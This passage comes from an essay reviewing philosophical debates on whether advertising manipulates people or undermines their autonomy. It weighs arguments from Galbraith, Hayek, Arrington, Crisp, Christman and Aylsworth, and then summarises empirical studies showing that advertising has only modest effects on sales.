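Harm is the most obvious objection to manipulation. It matters greatly in commerce because, as Sunstein notes, manipulated choices may benefit the manipulator instead of the person choosing. But some manipulation does people good. In one of Barnhill's cases, a stubborn patient won't take medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. A nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" and he smiles and takes it. If harm were the only objection, there would be no reason to wish she had persuaded him another way.

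Many writers object instead that manipulation undermines autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject every manipulative influence, since courtship often involves some. A defender of the autonomy objection can answer that false information makes people less able to achieve their own ends, which is a loss of autonomy in an ordinary sense. This answer works well for the false "only 2 left" claim, but less well for the cola film, whose viewers may not have any false information.

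Another objection is that manipulators treat people as instruments. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that manipulators use reasons as "causal levers" and don't care whether the reasons are good. Massimo Renzo (2025) adds that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends, rather than disabling it. The shopper who reads "only 2 left" acts sensibly when she buys shoes that she wants and believes are about to sell out, and the site relies on her doing so. This explains why people who discover such a trick feel insulted even if they like the shoes. Renzo thinks his account also covers the nurse, because she imposes a goal on the patient instead of leaving him free to decide.

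*Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen, 2025) rejects the claim that manipulation always shows disrespect. Cohen counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as quietly calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go on. His conclusion partly reflects how broadly he uses the word. Renzo could accept that these kindnesses are harmless but deny that they are manipulation.

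Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference, never simply because it is manipulation. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes Gibert's example of a saleswoman who shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will pay more for ties afterwards. The customer reasons worse as a result, but Gibert doesn't think the saleswoman has wronged him. On her view, the false "only 2 left" is wrong because it infringes a right not to be misled, and the salesman on the sofa presumably infringes the couple's right to be left alone in their home. The cola film is acceptable on this view unless it also infringes a right of this kind.

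Parmer objects that Gibert relies on a right not to be misled without giving a general theory of which rights people have. He also thinks she should explain why people so often complain about manipulation itself if it is never the real problem. In response to her examples from games and negotiation, he suggests that manipulation is wrong by default but that the conventions of a competition can permit it. A basketball player may taunt an opponent into taking bad shots because both have agreed to play. Such conventions hardly excuse the saleswoman, since a man who comes in to buy a tie hasn't agreed to a contest.

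Gibert's view explains the false stock message with very little theory, and it is a useful challenge to anyone who condemns the cola film. But it is hard to accept that the order of the suits and ties gives the customer no ground for complaint. If he found out, he would probably feel that the saleswoman had taken advantage of him, and "manipulation" seems the right word for what she did.

### Seductive advertisements for useful things

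Leiser, who thinks merchants should tell customers about better deals, is more accepting of persuasion. He approves of advertisements for things that people really need. His example is an insurance advertisement that led a young man to buy a policy a few days before he died. The policy gave his widow and small children a modest income.

Santilli (1983), in *The Informative and Persuasive Functions of Advertising*, thinks that persuading people by irrational means is always immoral because it denigrates human reason. He takes Leiser to mean that seductive methods are acceptable if the product is needed and the results are good, but he thinks that even if everybody needed milk, it would be wrong to use irrational appeals to get them to drink it. He considers truthful information always acceptable if its audience is mature enough for it, even when the service it describes is immoral. His example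 is someone who announces that he will drown a person of your choice at a reasonable price. Santilli finds nothing wrong with the announcement itself.

One of Santilli's arguments is that advertisers address a mass audience. For every young father who needs life insurance, he argued, thousands of people see the same advertisement and come to want a policy they don't need. He saw no feasible way to show such advertisements only to people who need the product, but he conceded that persuasion might be desirable for individuals whose needs are known. Online targeting has weakened this argument, since an insurer can now show its advertisement mainly to new parents.

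Santilli also argues that constant emotional appeals make a society worse at judging what it needs. Better targeting wouldn't solve this. But he supports the claim by asking readers what is plausible rather than with evidence. One moving film about life insurance can also hardly do much damage by itself. And he admits that even the driest classified advertisements tend to withhold information, so few real advertisements could meet his standard.

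Aylsworth gives a more careful defence of some seductive advertising. He imagines Ricardo, who gets all his news from social media. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wide range of views, but he keeps returning to a few partisan outlets. The site shows him advertisements that subtly suggest that reading widely will make him sexier, and he starts to read widely. Aylsworth thinks this may be acceptable if Ricardo would accept the method once he understood it. He compares Ricardo to a smoker who asks a hypnotist to help her quit and doesn't mind how. By the same standard, he condemns advertisements that play on a reader's unconscious fears to sell her things she doesn't need.

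Aylsworth's test is better than Leiser's because people can need a product and still object to how someone sold it to them. A father who needs life insurance, for example, might resent a film that terrified him into buying it. The test also makes better sense of the charity, whose donors are not the people in need. Most donors would probably not mind learning that the charity chose the photograph to move them, though they would mind if an actor had posed for it. Aylsworth thinks the vast majority of manipulative advertising would fail the test, because people don't usually want others to plant desires in them for profit.

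### Verdicts on the test advertisements

The false "only 2 left" is manipulative under every definition below, and only Klenk's leaves any doubt about whether the price of apples is. The definitions give different results for the cola film, mainly because they differ on whether a warm feeling can be faulty when nobody hides its source and it brings no false belief. The table assumes that the true stock message appears in plain text without a countdown, and that the charity's photograph arouses no more pity than the child's suffering deserves. "Bypassing reason" here covers the looser version and Stern's "subverting".

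| Definition | Price of apples | Cola film | "Only 2 left", true | "Only 2 left", false | Charity photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No | Borderline | No | Yes | No |
| Noggle in 1996: faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | No | Yes, mildly | No | Yes | No |
| Barnhill: the same, in ways that don't serve the target | No | Probably | No | Yes | No |
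| Faden and colleagues: pressure | No | No | No | Yes | Borderline |
| Sher: undermining normal decisions | No | Depends on what the company believes | No | Yes | Depends on what the charity believes |
| Noggle in 2025: inducing mistakes | No | Yes, mildly | No | Yes | No |
| Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons | Doubtful | Yes | Depends on why the site shows it | Yes | Depends on why the charity chose it |
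| Cohen: resemblance to typical cases | No | Borderline | No | Yes | Borderline |

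## Whether a desire created by advertising can be one's own

People who dislike the cola film often complain that it makes viewers want cola when they would have been content with water. This complaint is about whether a viewer who acts on that desire is still doing what she really wants, which is a separate question from whether the film deceives or pressures her.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

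The best-known version of this complaint comes from economics. Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1998, first published 1958) attacks the assumption that a rich country has as much reason to produce more goods as a poor one. Economists defended this assumption by saying that nobody can compare a man's pleasure in his new loafers with his relief, years earlier, when his roof stopped leaking. It was enough for them that he wants the loafers and that making them satisfies this want.

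Galbraith's argument against them has three premises:

1. Producing more consumer goods is urgent only if people's wants for them are urgent.
2. A want is not urgent if the process of satisfying it also created it.
3. In a rich society, production creates many of the wants that it satisfies.

It follows that much of a rich society's production is not urgent. Galbraith calls the link in the third premise the dependence effect. He thinks it works both because people want what they see their neighbours have bought and because producers use advertising, whose "central function is to create desires". American advertisers spent about $110 billion in 1987, though he accepts that not all of this went on creating wants. He adds that a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him about food, so a want that advertising can create is probably not very urgent.

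The second premise concerns where wants come from, not whether they are frivolous. Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. We would have good reason to make these things for him, however odd they are. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might ask whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. In another example, a kind man keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to fill them.

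### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepts that production creates most wants. He thinks people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denies that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original" with him. Schools employ writers to give children a taste for literature. If Galbraith were right that such wants are unimportant, literature, painting and music would have little value.

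Hayek also distinguishes between influencing a want and determining it. Every producer tries to make people want its product, but its rivals promote theirs too, and people also learn from their neighbours, so no single producer can determine what a particular customer will want. Hayek concedes that if one could, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

The example of literature refutes the second premise as Galbraith states it. It also refutes the popular idea that a desire is a person's own only if it would have arisen without outside help, since hardly any desire meets that standard.

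But the example does not rebut the story about the demons. A reader who acquires a taste for Austen gains a pleasure she didn't have before. A man who buys deodorant because a commercial made him anxious about his smell spends $2 and still feels slightly worse than he did before he saw the commercial. Production created both wants, but only the reader is better off for having hers. Galbraith could therefore replace his second premise with a narrower one: satisfying a want is no benefit overall if it only removes a discomfort that the producer caused. This is plausible, but he would then have to show that much of what rich countries produce is like the deodorant, and he can't show that from the size of advertising budgets.

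Hayek's comparison with schools also helps advertisers less than he suggests. A good teacher who gives pupils a taste for Austen also teaches them to judge her books, and some will decide they prefer Trollope. The cola film doesn't help viewers judge drinks.

Whether a want is urgent is also a different question from whether it is a person's own. A stamp collector's wish for one more stamp is entirely his own but not urgent. A heroin addict's craving is very urgent, but he may wish he didn't have it.

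### Autonomous desire

Arrington and Crisp both consider whether a desire created by advertising can be one's own. Arrington defends advertising by examining four concepts: autonomous desire, rational desire, free choice and control. Crisp replies to him on each.

Arrington imagines seeing a commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a hair colouring, and suddenly wanting to look young again. Like Hayek, he doesn't think this desire belongs to someone else just because a commercial caused it. He compares it to his desire to hear the music of Satie, which he hadn't always liked, but which was his own desire when he first had it.

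Arrington uses an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to separate the desires that are a person's own from those that aren't. A first-order desire is for something, such as a cigarette, and a second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. A kleptomaniac who seeks treatment wants to steal but disowns that desire. Arrington counts a desire as autonomous if the person has a second-order desire to keep and fulfil it.

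Some advertising fails this test. A commercial that Arrington hated drilled the name of A-1 Steak Sauce into his head, and he disowns the desire it gave him for the sauce. But he says he fully accepts most of the desires he gets from advertising. His most vivid evidence is that he often buys the same product again and again "without regret or remorse". When he stops buying something, the desire has usually just faded.

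Crisp replies that many people also have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated "without our knowledge, and for no good reason". He imagines a different commercial for the hair colouring, in which a man uses it and then appears in a position of authority, surrounded by admiring women. A viewer may say he buys the product to look young, but his real motive is an unconscious desire for power and sex. He could not admit to himself that this was a good reason to colour his hair. Since he also wants not to be manipulated, his desire for the product fails Arrington's own test.

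Crisp allows some hidden influence. A skilled actor, for example, works on an audience through unconscious body language, and the audience accepts this as part of the entertainment. But he thinks shoppers should be able to judge products on their merits, so they have no good reason to accept manipulation. Repeat purchases don't convince him otherwise, because they may only show that the persuasion was very effective.

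Repeat purchases don't show whether a buyer regrets having a desire, which is what matters on Arrington's account. A smoker may buy the same brand every day for thirty years while wishing that he didn't want it.

However, wanting not to be manipulated is different from wanting to be rid of a desire that manipulation produced. Suppose a man tricks his sister into going to a concert by telling her it is a lecture, and she falls in love with the cello. She may resent the trick and still be glad that she loves the cello. The same could be true of a cola drinker who learns how the film affected him. Crisp suggests that people who don't mind being manipulated may themselves be victims of "profound manipulation". This may be true of some of them, but if he says it of everyone who disagrees, nothing a contented cola drinker says could count against his view.

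### Rational desire

Critics also complain that the desires advertising creates are irrational, because buyers don't know enough about the products. Arrington replies that nobody knows all the facts about any product, and that many of them don't matter. Which facts about a car's engine matter, for example, depends on what the buyer wants from a car. So he calls a desire rational if it rests on information about how to satisfy desires the person already has. Advertisements often provide such information. Like Levitt, he counts feelings among the things people buy, so he even defends Revlon's promise of an "adventure in paradise".

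The philosopher David Braybrooke argued that people might want quite different things if they had better information and more options. Arrington calls this claim empty because it is true of every desire. For example, we wouldn't want shelter if we lived in a tropical paradise. But Arrington overlooks whether the desire depends on a mistake. A man who wants a house in a cold place isn't mistaken about that place, even if he wouldn't want a house in the tropics. A shopper who would put back the $8 ibuprofen if she knew that the $4 box contained the same drug is mistaken about the boxes in front of her.

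Crisp objects that a desire can't be rational if other people produced it by interfering with someone's tastes "against [their] will and without [their] knowledge". In his example, a woman could not justify buying Pongo Peach by explaining that she has an unconscious desire for adventure and an advertisement linked the product with it. For the same reason, he thinks an advertisement would fail if it asked, "Do you have a feeling of adventure?" and told people who did to use a certain brand of cosmetics, though such an open appeal might work better for a course in mountain climbing.

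Crisp's condition concerns where a desire came from, which is a strange test of whether it is rational. An advertisement might exploit a man's unconscious fears to sell him a smoke alarm, but he would still have excellent reasons to want one.

His imaginary cosmetics advertisement is more useful because it suggests a test, which is to state an appeal openly and ask whether it would still work. "Lonely? Drink our cola" would probably sell very little, while "This child is hungry, and your money will feed her" could still raise plenty. The test isn't perfect, since some people knowingly buy an expensive watch to impress colleagues but would be embarrassed by an advertisement that said so.

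### Free choice

Arrington says that people act freely if they act for a reason, meaning that they can name considerations that justify the act in their own minds. People who act on a whim have no reason in mind, but they still act voluntarily if they would have acted differently had they known of a good reason to. If they know of such a reason and follow the impulse anyway, they act compulsively.

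Arrington's example is a Mazda RX-7 sports car, which television has given him a strong urge to buy. If he bought one knowing that his family would then go dangerously short of food, he would be a victim of compulsion. He would not be a victim if he resisted the urge or could afford the car. Arrington concludes that advertising occasionally takes away free choice but usually doesn't. He says much the same about subliminal advertising, because most people's unconscious desires are not strong enough to overwhelm their reasons.

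Crisp answers by imagining that an "Evil Genius" has put electrodes in his brain and makes him dance a jig. If someone asks why he is dancing, he says he enjoys it. On Arrington's definition he is dancing freely, because he can offer a reason that satisfies him. Crisp thinks persuasive advertising puts shoppers in a similar position. They say they bought ice cream because they like it, but they never weighed any reasons.

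The ice cream example comes from a story that both philosophers repeat, about a New Jersey cinema that flashed hidden advertisements during films and sold far more at the concession stand. Aylsworth notes that the story is almost certainly false. Nobody has managed to reproduce the result, and later researchers have called the original study a hoax. Crisp can still use the story as an imaginary case, but it is not evidence that real advertising works like an electrode.

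The Evil Genius refutes Arrington's definition of a free act, since people can invent a reason for almost anything they find themselves doing. His account of voluntary action is harder to refute, because it depends on how someone would respond to a good reason for stopping. The dancer would presumably keep dancing if the floor caught fire. Most people who have seen the cola film would buy something else if the price of cola tripled or their doctor told them to avoid sugar.

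Crisp doubts that buyers act voluntarily even in this sense. He expects that cinemagoers who learned about the hidden advertisements would resent them and still buy the ice cream. But someone who craves ice cream may reasonably think the origin of the craving is a poor reason to go without.

Arrington's account of compulsion counts far too many acts as compulsive. A man on a diet who eats a second biscuit knows of a good reason not to, but he could probably have stopped. By Arrington's standard he acted compulsively, and so did everyone who has bought chocolate at a checkout against their better judgement. Arrington therefore needs to distinguish weakness from compulsion before he can say that advertising rarely takes away free choice.

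### Control

Arrington proposes that one person controls another's behaviour if three conditions hold:

1. The controller intends the other person to act in a certain way.
2. This intention is effective in causing the act.
3. The controller intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions of the act are satisfied.

The third condition is meant to distinguish brainwashing from education. A brainwasher arranges everything needed to produce a belief, while a teacher offers information that students can accept or reject. Arrington argues that advertisers are like teachers in this respect because they rely on desires people already have. A commercial for hair colouring influences only viewers who would like to look younger. He also doubts that Mazda intends any particular viewer to buy a car, since it may only hope that they will.

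Crisp returns to the Evil Genius to show that the third condition is too strict. Suppose the electrodes work only because the victim already has an unconscious desire for power, which they link to dancing. The Evil Genius has relied on an existing desire, but it would be absurd to deny that he controls the dancer. Similarly, an ordinary kidnapper relies on the parents' love for their child, which he did nothing to create, and he can control what they do very effectively.

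In Crisp's account, control means causing people to act for reasons they could not accept as good. A student can learn that her beliefs came from her education and still think they are true, whereas a victim of brainwashing could not go on believing hers if she accepted the explanation of where they came from.

This account better explains the difference between teaching and brainwashing, but "control" is too strong for some of the cases it covers. If a friend flatters a man into lending her his car, he may act for a reason he would be ashamed to give, but she doesn't control him. "Control" suggests that the controller can usually get the result she wants. A cola company that shows its film to a million people and sells drinks to a few thousand more of them has influenced those buyers, perhaps unfairly, but it has far less power than the Evil Genius.

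Crisp concludes that all persuasive advertising overrides autonomy, and is therefore wrong unless something outweighs that harm to autonomy. Arrington tentatively concludes that advertising may violate autonomy, but not often. He leaves open whether the harm to "a few poor souls" would justify restricting advertising.

### The values behind second-order desires

Arrington concedes in a footnote that if advertisers intentionally shape people's basic desires, instead of directing existing desires towards particular products, they control their customers.

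Some critics believe that advertising does something close to this. As Aylsworth reports, Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising encourages an "uncritical acceptance of the consumer lifestyle as a whole". If that is true, Arrington's test of autonomous desire proves very little. People who ask themselves whether they want to want a new car will say yes, because they are judging the desire by values that also came from advertising. Lippke is concerned less with any one advertisement's claims about its product than with the assumptions that thousands of advertisements share. One such assumption, found in the cola film, is that a perfect day at the beach includes buying something.

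Sneddon (2001), in *Advertising and deep autonomy*, distinguishes the autonomy of choices, which he calls shallow, from the autonomy of persons, which he calls deep. Deep autonomy, which he bases on the work of the philosopher Charles Taylor, is the capacity to question one's whole idea of a good life. To do this well, people need to be open to other ways of living and have a language rich enough to describe them. Sneddon thinks advertising damages both this openness and this language. For example, a man might choose carefully between two cars without ever considering that he could work fewer hours and do without a car.

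John Waide accepts Arrington's view that associative advertising need not violate autonomy, but he objects to its effect on character. *True Consumer Autonomy* (Hyman, Kostyk and Trafimow, 2023) quotes his description of advertisements as "a cultural bombardment with an ideology of acquisitiveness". According to Aylsworth, Waide worries that people will pursue goods instead of virtues and so become worse and probably less happy. This objection applies only to advertising that promotes materialism, so it doesn't cover the charity's photograph.

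If Lippke is right, we can't measure autonomy just by comparing what people want with what they buy, which is roughly what Hyman and colleagues propose. They found 27 statements in the literature about what consumer autonomy means, and these agreed so little that they offer a mathematical definition instead. In their example, Patricia wants to be frugal but buys a timeshare in Florida after seeing an emotional advertisement, so her will and her choice don't match. They define "true" autonomy as how well the two would match if chance played no part, and "actual" autonomy as how well they match in real life, where people waver and shops run out of stock.

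Their model builds on the psychologist Charles Spearman's work on measurement. In his standard formula, inconsistency weakens the correlation between two things, which here gives

actual autonomy = true autonomy × √(reliability of wants × reliability of choices).

Reliability is how consistent a person's wants or choices are from one occasion to the next. If true autonomy is 0.8 and the reliabilities of wants and choices are both 0.5, actual autonomy is 0.4. If a campaign then lowers true autonomy to 0.7 but makes people more consistent, raising both reliabilities to 0.8, actual autonomy rises to 0.56. Hyman and colleagues call it surprising that marketing could lower one kind of autonomy while raising the other. But Lippke's ideal consumer, who always wants what advertisements recommend and always buys it, would score perfectly on both kinds.

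### Whether this standard is too high

Anne Cunningham replied in 2003 that Sneddon's standard limits autonomy to the small number of people who "actively self-reflect on the deep questions of life's meaning" (quoted in Aylsworth). She argues that a committed Catholic would also fail to meet it, since people who have accepted an ideology have little reason to look for values outside it. She also thinks a belief in capitalism can be an authentic part of who someone is.

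Aylsworth defends Sneddon against parts of this reply. Autonomy comes in degrees, so someone who rarely asks deep questions may be less autonomous without lacking autonomy. Sneddon may also require only the capacity to ask such questions, which a Catholic can have without using it regularly. And people can adopt an ideology such as Catholicism autonomously or not, so the important question is how they came to accept it.

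The comparison with religion also shows why advertising might be a special case. Catholics live among Protestants and atheists who openly tell them that they are wrong. Rival cola companies disagree about which cola to drink, but neither pays to tell people that tap water is fine. Hayek's point that producers compete for influence is therefore less reassuring, because they all encourage people to buy things. Still, people hear other views from parents, churches and novelists, and the American public, which bought Packard's attack on advertisers in huge numbers, had clearly not lost the ability to question them.

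Whether advertising has narrowed people's idea of a good life is a factual question that a definition of autonomy cannot settle. If it has, that would be a reason to have less advertising or to keep some places free of it. But it would hardly show that the cola company wronged a particular viewer with one film, because one film could have changed her values only very slightly.

Some philosophers set an even higher standard. Villarán (2015), in *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy*, draws on Kant, for whom autonomy means acting out of respect for the moral law. On this view, advertising threatens autonomy when it encourages people to follow self-interested desires instead. Aylsworth replies that a picture of starving children may lead someone to give money, as duty requires, even if the motive is pity. Like Crisp, he thinks Kant's standard is too demanding for judging advertisements.

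### Christman's historical account

Arrington's test depends only on what a person wants at one moment, so a desire could pass even if a clever enough manipulator had created both it and the second-order desire to keep it. The test also leaves open what makes the second-order desire autonomous. If it must be approved by a third-order desire, then the third needs a fourth to approve it, and so on without end.

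In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed looking at how a desire developed. On his account, which Aylsworth quotes, a desire is autonomous under three conditions:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted it if they had paid attention.
2. This lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
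3. The person's self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The first condition is the main test, and the others rule out desires that pass it without being autonomous. A brainwashed cult member may look back on how she came to want to live in the cult's compound and find nothing wrong. Her desire still isn't autonomous if the cult has damaged her ability to reflect, or if she is deceiving herself. Young children probably can't meet the third condition for desires that come from advertising, but ordinary adults can, because it requires only minimally rational reflection.

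On this account, Hayek is right about novels, because a reader who remembers the teacher who gave her a taste for Austen will usually be grateful. The account also explains why the woman with the cello is a hard case. She objects to her brother's trick but not to the hour of music that followed, and her answer may depend on which of these she considers part of the process.

The account can't fully answer Lippke, though. If advertising has shaped someone's values, she will use those values to judge how advertising shaped her. Christman can say that the second condition rules out her judgment if advertising has inhibited her self-reflection. But then we need a separate way to tell whether it has, and Lippke and Cunningham would disagree about this.

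### Maya and Ricardo

Aylsworth uses Christman's account to correct Crisp's, and imagines two people who get all their news from social media. The sites Maya uses have a detailed psychological profile of her and are designed to keep her online as long as possible. They show her stories and advertisements that play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. If asked why, she can give reasons, but she actually bought them out of fear.

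Ricardo had said he wanted to read more widely, and his favourite site got him to do it by suggesting that it would make him sexier. He now says he enjoys the articles. Like Maya, he is wrong about his own motive.

On Crisp's view, both sites have violated their user's autonomy on all four counts. Maya and Ricardo each have a desire that conflicts with their wish not to be manipulated, and neither desire is the result of rational persuasion. They can't weigh a reason they are unaware of, and someone else has caused their actions.

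Christman's account can separate the two cases. If Maya learned how the sites had used her fears, she would reject the process, so her desires for the products are not autonomous. Ricardo might not reject it, because the site was helping him do something he had said he wanted to do. Aylsworth claims only that Ricardo might accept it. Someone else in his position could find the method repugnant, and for that person the same desire would not be autonomous.

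The cases differ in several ways, so it isn't obvious which difference matters. Maya's sites use fear and sell her useless things, while Ricardo's site uses attraction and gets him to read newspapers. If Maya had told a site that she kept putting off making her home safer, and it had used her fear of fire to sell her a smoke alarm, she might be as forgiving as Ricardo. This suggests that the person's stated goal matters more than the emotion the site uses.

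Aylsworth similarly varies the case of Samantha, the smoker. She now tells a social media site that she would like to quit, instead of going to a hypnotist. The site shows her advertisements that link smoking with low status until she buys nicotine patches and stops. He argues that she may be more autonomous as a result, because she has lost a desire she never wanted.

Approving of a goal doesn't always make the desire for it one's own. Aylsworth says he would be happy for an app to manipulate him into exercising, for example by reminding him how many days in a row he has managed. But he would need to ask why he wants to exercise. If the reason is an unrealistic body ideal that others forced on him, his desire to exercise may not be his own.

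One difficulty with this approach is that Ricardo agreed to the goal but never to the method. Samantha told the hypnotist that she didn't mind how he helped her quit, whereas the company behind Ricardo's site had to guess what he would say. Companies tend to assume that people would agree when they stand to make money from it. Ricardo's answer could also depend on when he learned of the plan. He might have refused if the company had told him in advance, but might laugh about it a year later, when he enjoys reading widely. Christman's first condition seems to allow either answer, depending on which moment of reflection counts.

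### Most persuasive advertising

In *Autonomy and Advertising*, Aylsworth calls desires that are not a person's own "alien". He thinks the desires produced by persuasive advertising are mostly alien, because most of this advertising manipulates people for profit. He includes his own desire for Coca-Cola, since he could not rationally endorse the link between the drink and youthful exuberance.

This conclusion is plausible for advertisements like Maya's, but he infers too quickly from the profit motive that people would reject the process. People know that bakers bake for profit, and they don't disown their desire for bread. They are more likely to object to the method, some more strongly than others. If most cola drinkers wouldn't mind learning how the swimmers affected them, then on Christman's account their desire for cola is their own, provided their indifference isn't self-deception.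 Aylsworth's desire would still be alien, although he saw the same advertisements.

The test gives a different kind of result for the false "only 2 left". The shopper may have wanted the shoes for weeks, but the site created her desire to buy them today, and she would certainly reject how it did so.

Aylsworth's view also helps to assess graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Tobacco companies successfully challenged an American requirement to print them, and the judges objected that the pictures were "crafted to evoke a strong emotional response". Crisp's reasoning seems to support the companies, at least if the pictures influence smokers without their knowledge. On Aylsworth's view, it matters whether smokers would accept being frightened this way. Many who want to quit probably would. A smoker who is happy to go on smoking might not, and the case for showing him the pictures would then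 have to rest on his health instead of his autonomy.

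## How strongly advertising changes what people buy

Most people who worry that advertising creates desires assume it is good at doing so. The Pontifical Council for Social Communications, a Vatican body, called advertising "a pervasive, powerful force" in 1997, and Galbraith's argument depends on it being strong enough to produce many of a rich society's wants. Those who defend advertising as a way to match buyers with sellers must also assume it has some power, because a roofer's advertisement can't match customers with the roofer if it changes nobody's choice.

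Michael Phillips argues in *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising* (1997) that critics greatly overestimate how much manipulative advertising changes what people buy. He concedes that if it works as they say, it is probably unethical under most or all of the standards he applies (utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, autonomy and virtue ethics). But he reads the empirical research as showing that it has less effect than critics claim, both on how much people consume and on which brands they choose. He concludes that the ethical case against manipulative advertising fails, along with much of the political case for controlling it.

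Economists have measured the effects of advertising much better since 1997, and on the whole their results support his factual claim.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

Economists usually express how strongly advertising affects sales as an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when a company advertises 1 per cent more. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, 10 per cent more advertising would raise sales by about 5 per cent.

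In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated how strongly television advertising affected sales of 288 established American brands of packaged consumer goods, using sales data from more than 12,000 shops between 2010 and 2014. This effect is hard to isolate because companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most. An ice cream maker that advertises in July will see high sales in July even if the advertisements have no effect. But companies buy most television time in bulk and far in advance, so the amount of advertising in a particular city in a particular week is partly a matter of chance. The researchers therefore compared sales in the same shop in weeks with more and less advertising, after adjusting for the season, national trends, prices and competitors' advertising.

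The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the adjustments for shop, season and trend, the median would have been about twice as high. Comparing shops on either side of television market borders gave almost the same result as the main method.

The median brand had sales of about $341 million a year and spent $10.5 million on television advertising. If such a brand advertised 10 per cent more, it would spend an extra $1.05 million. With an elasticity of 0.014, its sales would rise by 0.14 per cent, or about $480,000. At a manufacturer's margin of 30 cents on each dollar, it would earn about $143,000 and lose 86 per cent of the extra spending. Shapiro and colleagues did a more careful calculation for each brand, week by week, and found a median loss of 88 per cent. Sales respond far more to price cuts,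 with the median brand selling about 1.6 per cent more for every 1 per cent off the price.

For more than 80 per cent of the brands, an average week of advertising cost more than it earned, and only about a third seemed to earn more from their advertising as a whole than it cost. This weakens the argument that companies would not spend billions on something that doesn't work. Shapiro and his co-authors suggest that managers may fear for their careers if they reveal that their campaigns lose money, or may believe inflated estimates themselves. This is also a problem for Nelson's argument, since if managers misjudge what advertising earns, a tuna may be heavily advertised because they are overconfident rather than because it is good.

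However, these figures measure the effect of additional advertising for brands that nearly everyone already knows, not the effect of advertising over a lifetime. The calculation assumes that each week's advertising keeps 90 per cent of its force in the following week, and it counts the effects for only a year, so it would miss most of the effect on a child who sees the cola film of dancing swimmers and then drinks cola for fifty years. It also treats the reputation a brand built before 2010 as part of the baseline rather than as an effect of advertising. The study is therefore good evidence against the view that a campaign can make viewers buy whatever a company likes, but much weaker evidence against Lippke's view that thousands of advertisements together shape people's values.

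### Paying for customers who were coming anyway

A website can record who saw an advertisement and who then bought something, which should make online advertising easier to measure. But people who see an advertisement for running shoes were often already looking for them and might have bought them anyway.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, describes what happened when the auction site eBay stopped paying for some of the advertisements that search engines showed above their ordinary results. eBay first stopped advertising on searches that included the word "eBay" on two search engines. Of the visitors who would have arrived through those advertisements, 99.5 per cent clicked on the free link below instead. eBay then switched off its other Google search advertisements, for words such as "guitar", in some regions of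 the United States and kept them on in others. Sales barely differed between the regions. Conventional statistical methods had suggested a return of more than 1,600 per cent on this advertising, but the experiment gave an estimate of minus 63 per cent.

The small average effect covers two groups of users who responded differently. The advertisements brought in people who had never or seldom bought from eBay, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought just as much without the advertisements. The result also depends on eBay being famous. A small guitar shop has no regular customers typing its name into Google, so the same advertisement might be worth a great deal to the shop and to a guitarist who has never heard of it.

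eBay's inflated estimate was not a freak. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, took 15 American experiments on Facebook in which chance decided who could see an advertisement, and checked whether standard methods could recover the right answer without using the experiment. The methods overestimated the effect, and in half of the studies they were wrong by a factor of three.

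Even good experiments leave a lot of uncertainty, because what people buy varies so much for other reasons. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), by Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, examined 25 large online experiments. The typical margin of error was so wide that a company often could not tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money. A campaign may therefore have had a modest effect even if the result was "not statistically different from zero", though hardly one as powerful as Phillips's opponents had in mind.

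### Advertisements matched to personality

A critic could reply that these averages are for crude advertisements, and that a message designed for a particular kind of person would do much more. The best-known evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), for which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three Facebook campaigns before generative AI could write the advertisements.

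Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had "liked", though not by personality. The researchers used a database of millions of users' likes and personality test results to learn which likes were typical of extraverts and which of introverts. Liking the science fiction series *Stargate*, for instance, was a sign of introversion. They then advertised a British beauty retailer to women in both groups. Some advertisements were written for extraverts ("Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)") and others for introverts ("Beauty doesn't have to shout"). Each group saw both kinds.

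Women who saw the advertisement that matched their group were 54 per cent more likely to buy than those who saw a mismatched one, but the campaign led to only 390 purchases among the 3.1 million or so women it reached. The matching advertisements produced 238 purchases among nearly 1.58 million women, and the mismatched ones 152 among 1.55 million, a difference of about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. Matching had no effect on how many women clicked.

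In the second campaign, for a crossword app, people were 31 per cent more likely to install it if the message matched their openness to new experiences. Nearly all of this effect came from people low in openness. The third campaign sold a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. A message that began "Phew! Hard day?" did about 15 per cent better than the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!" Matz and colleagues offer some evidence that this was not just because the new message appealed more to everybody.

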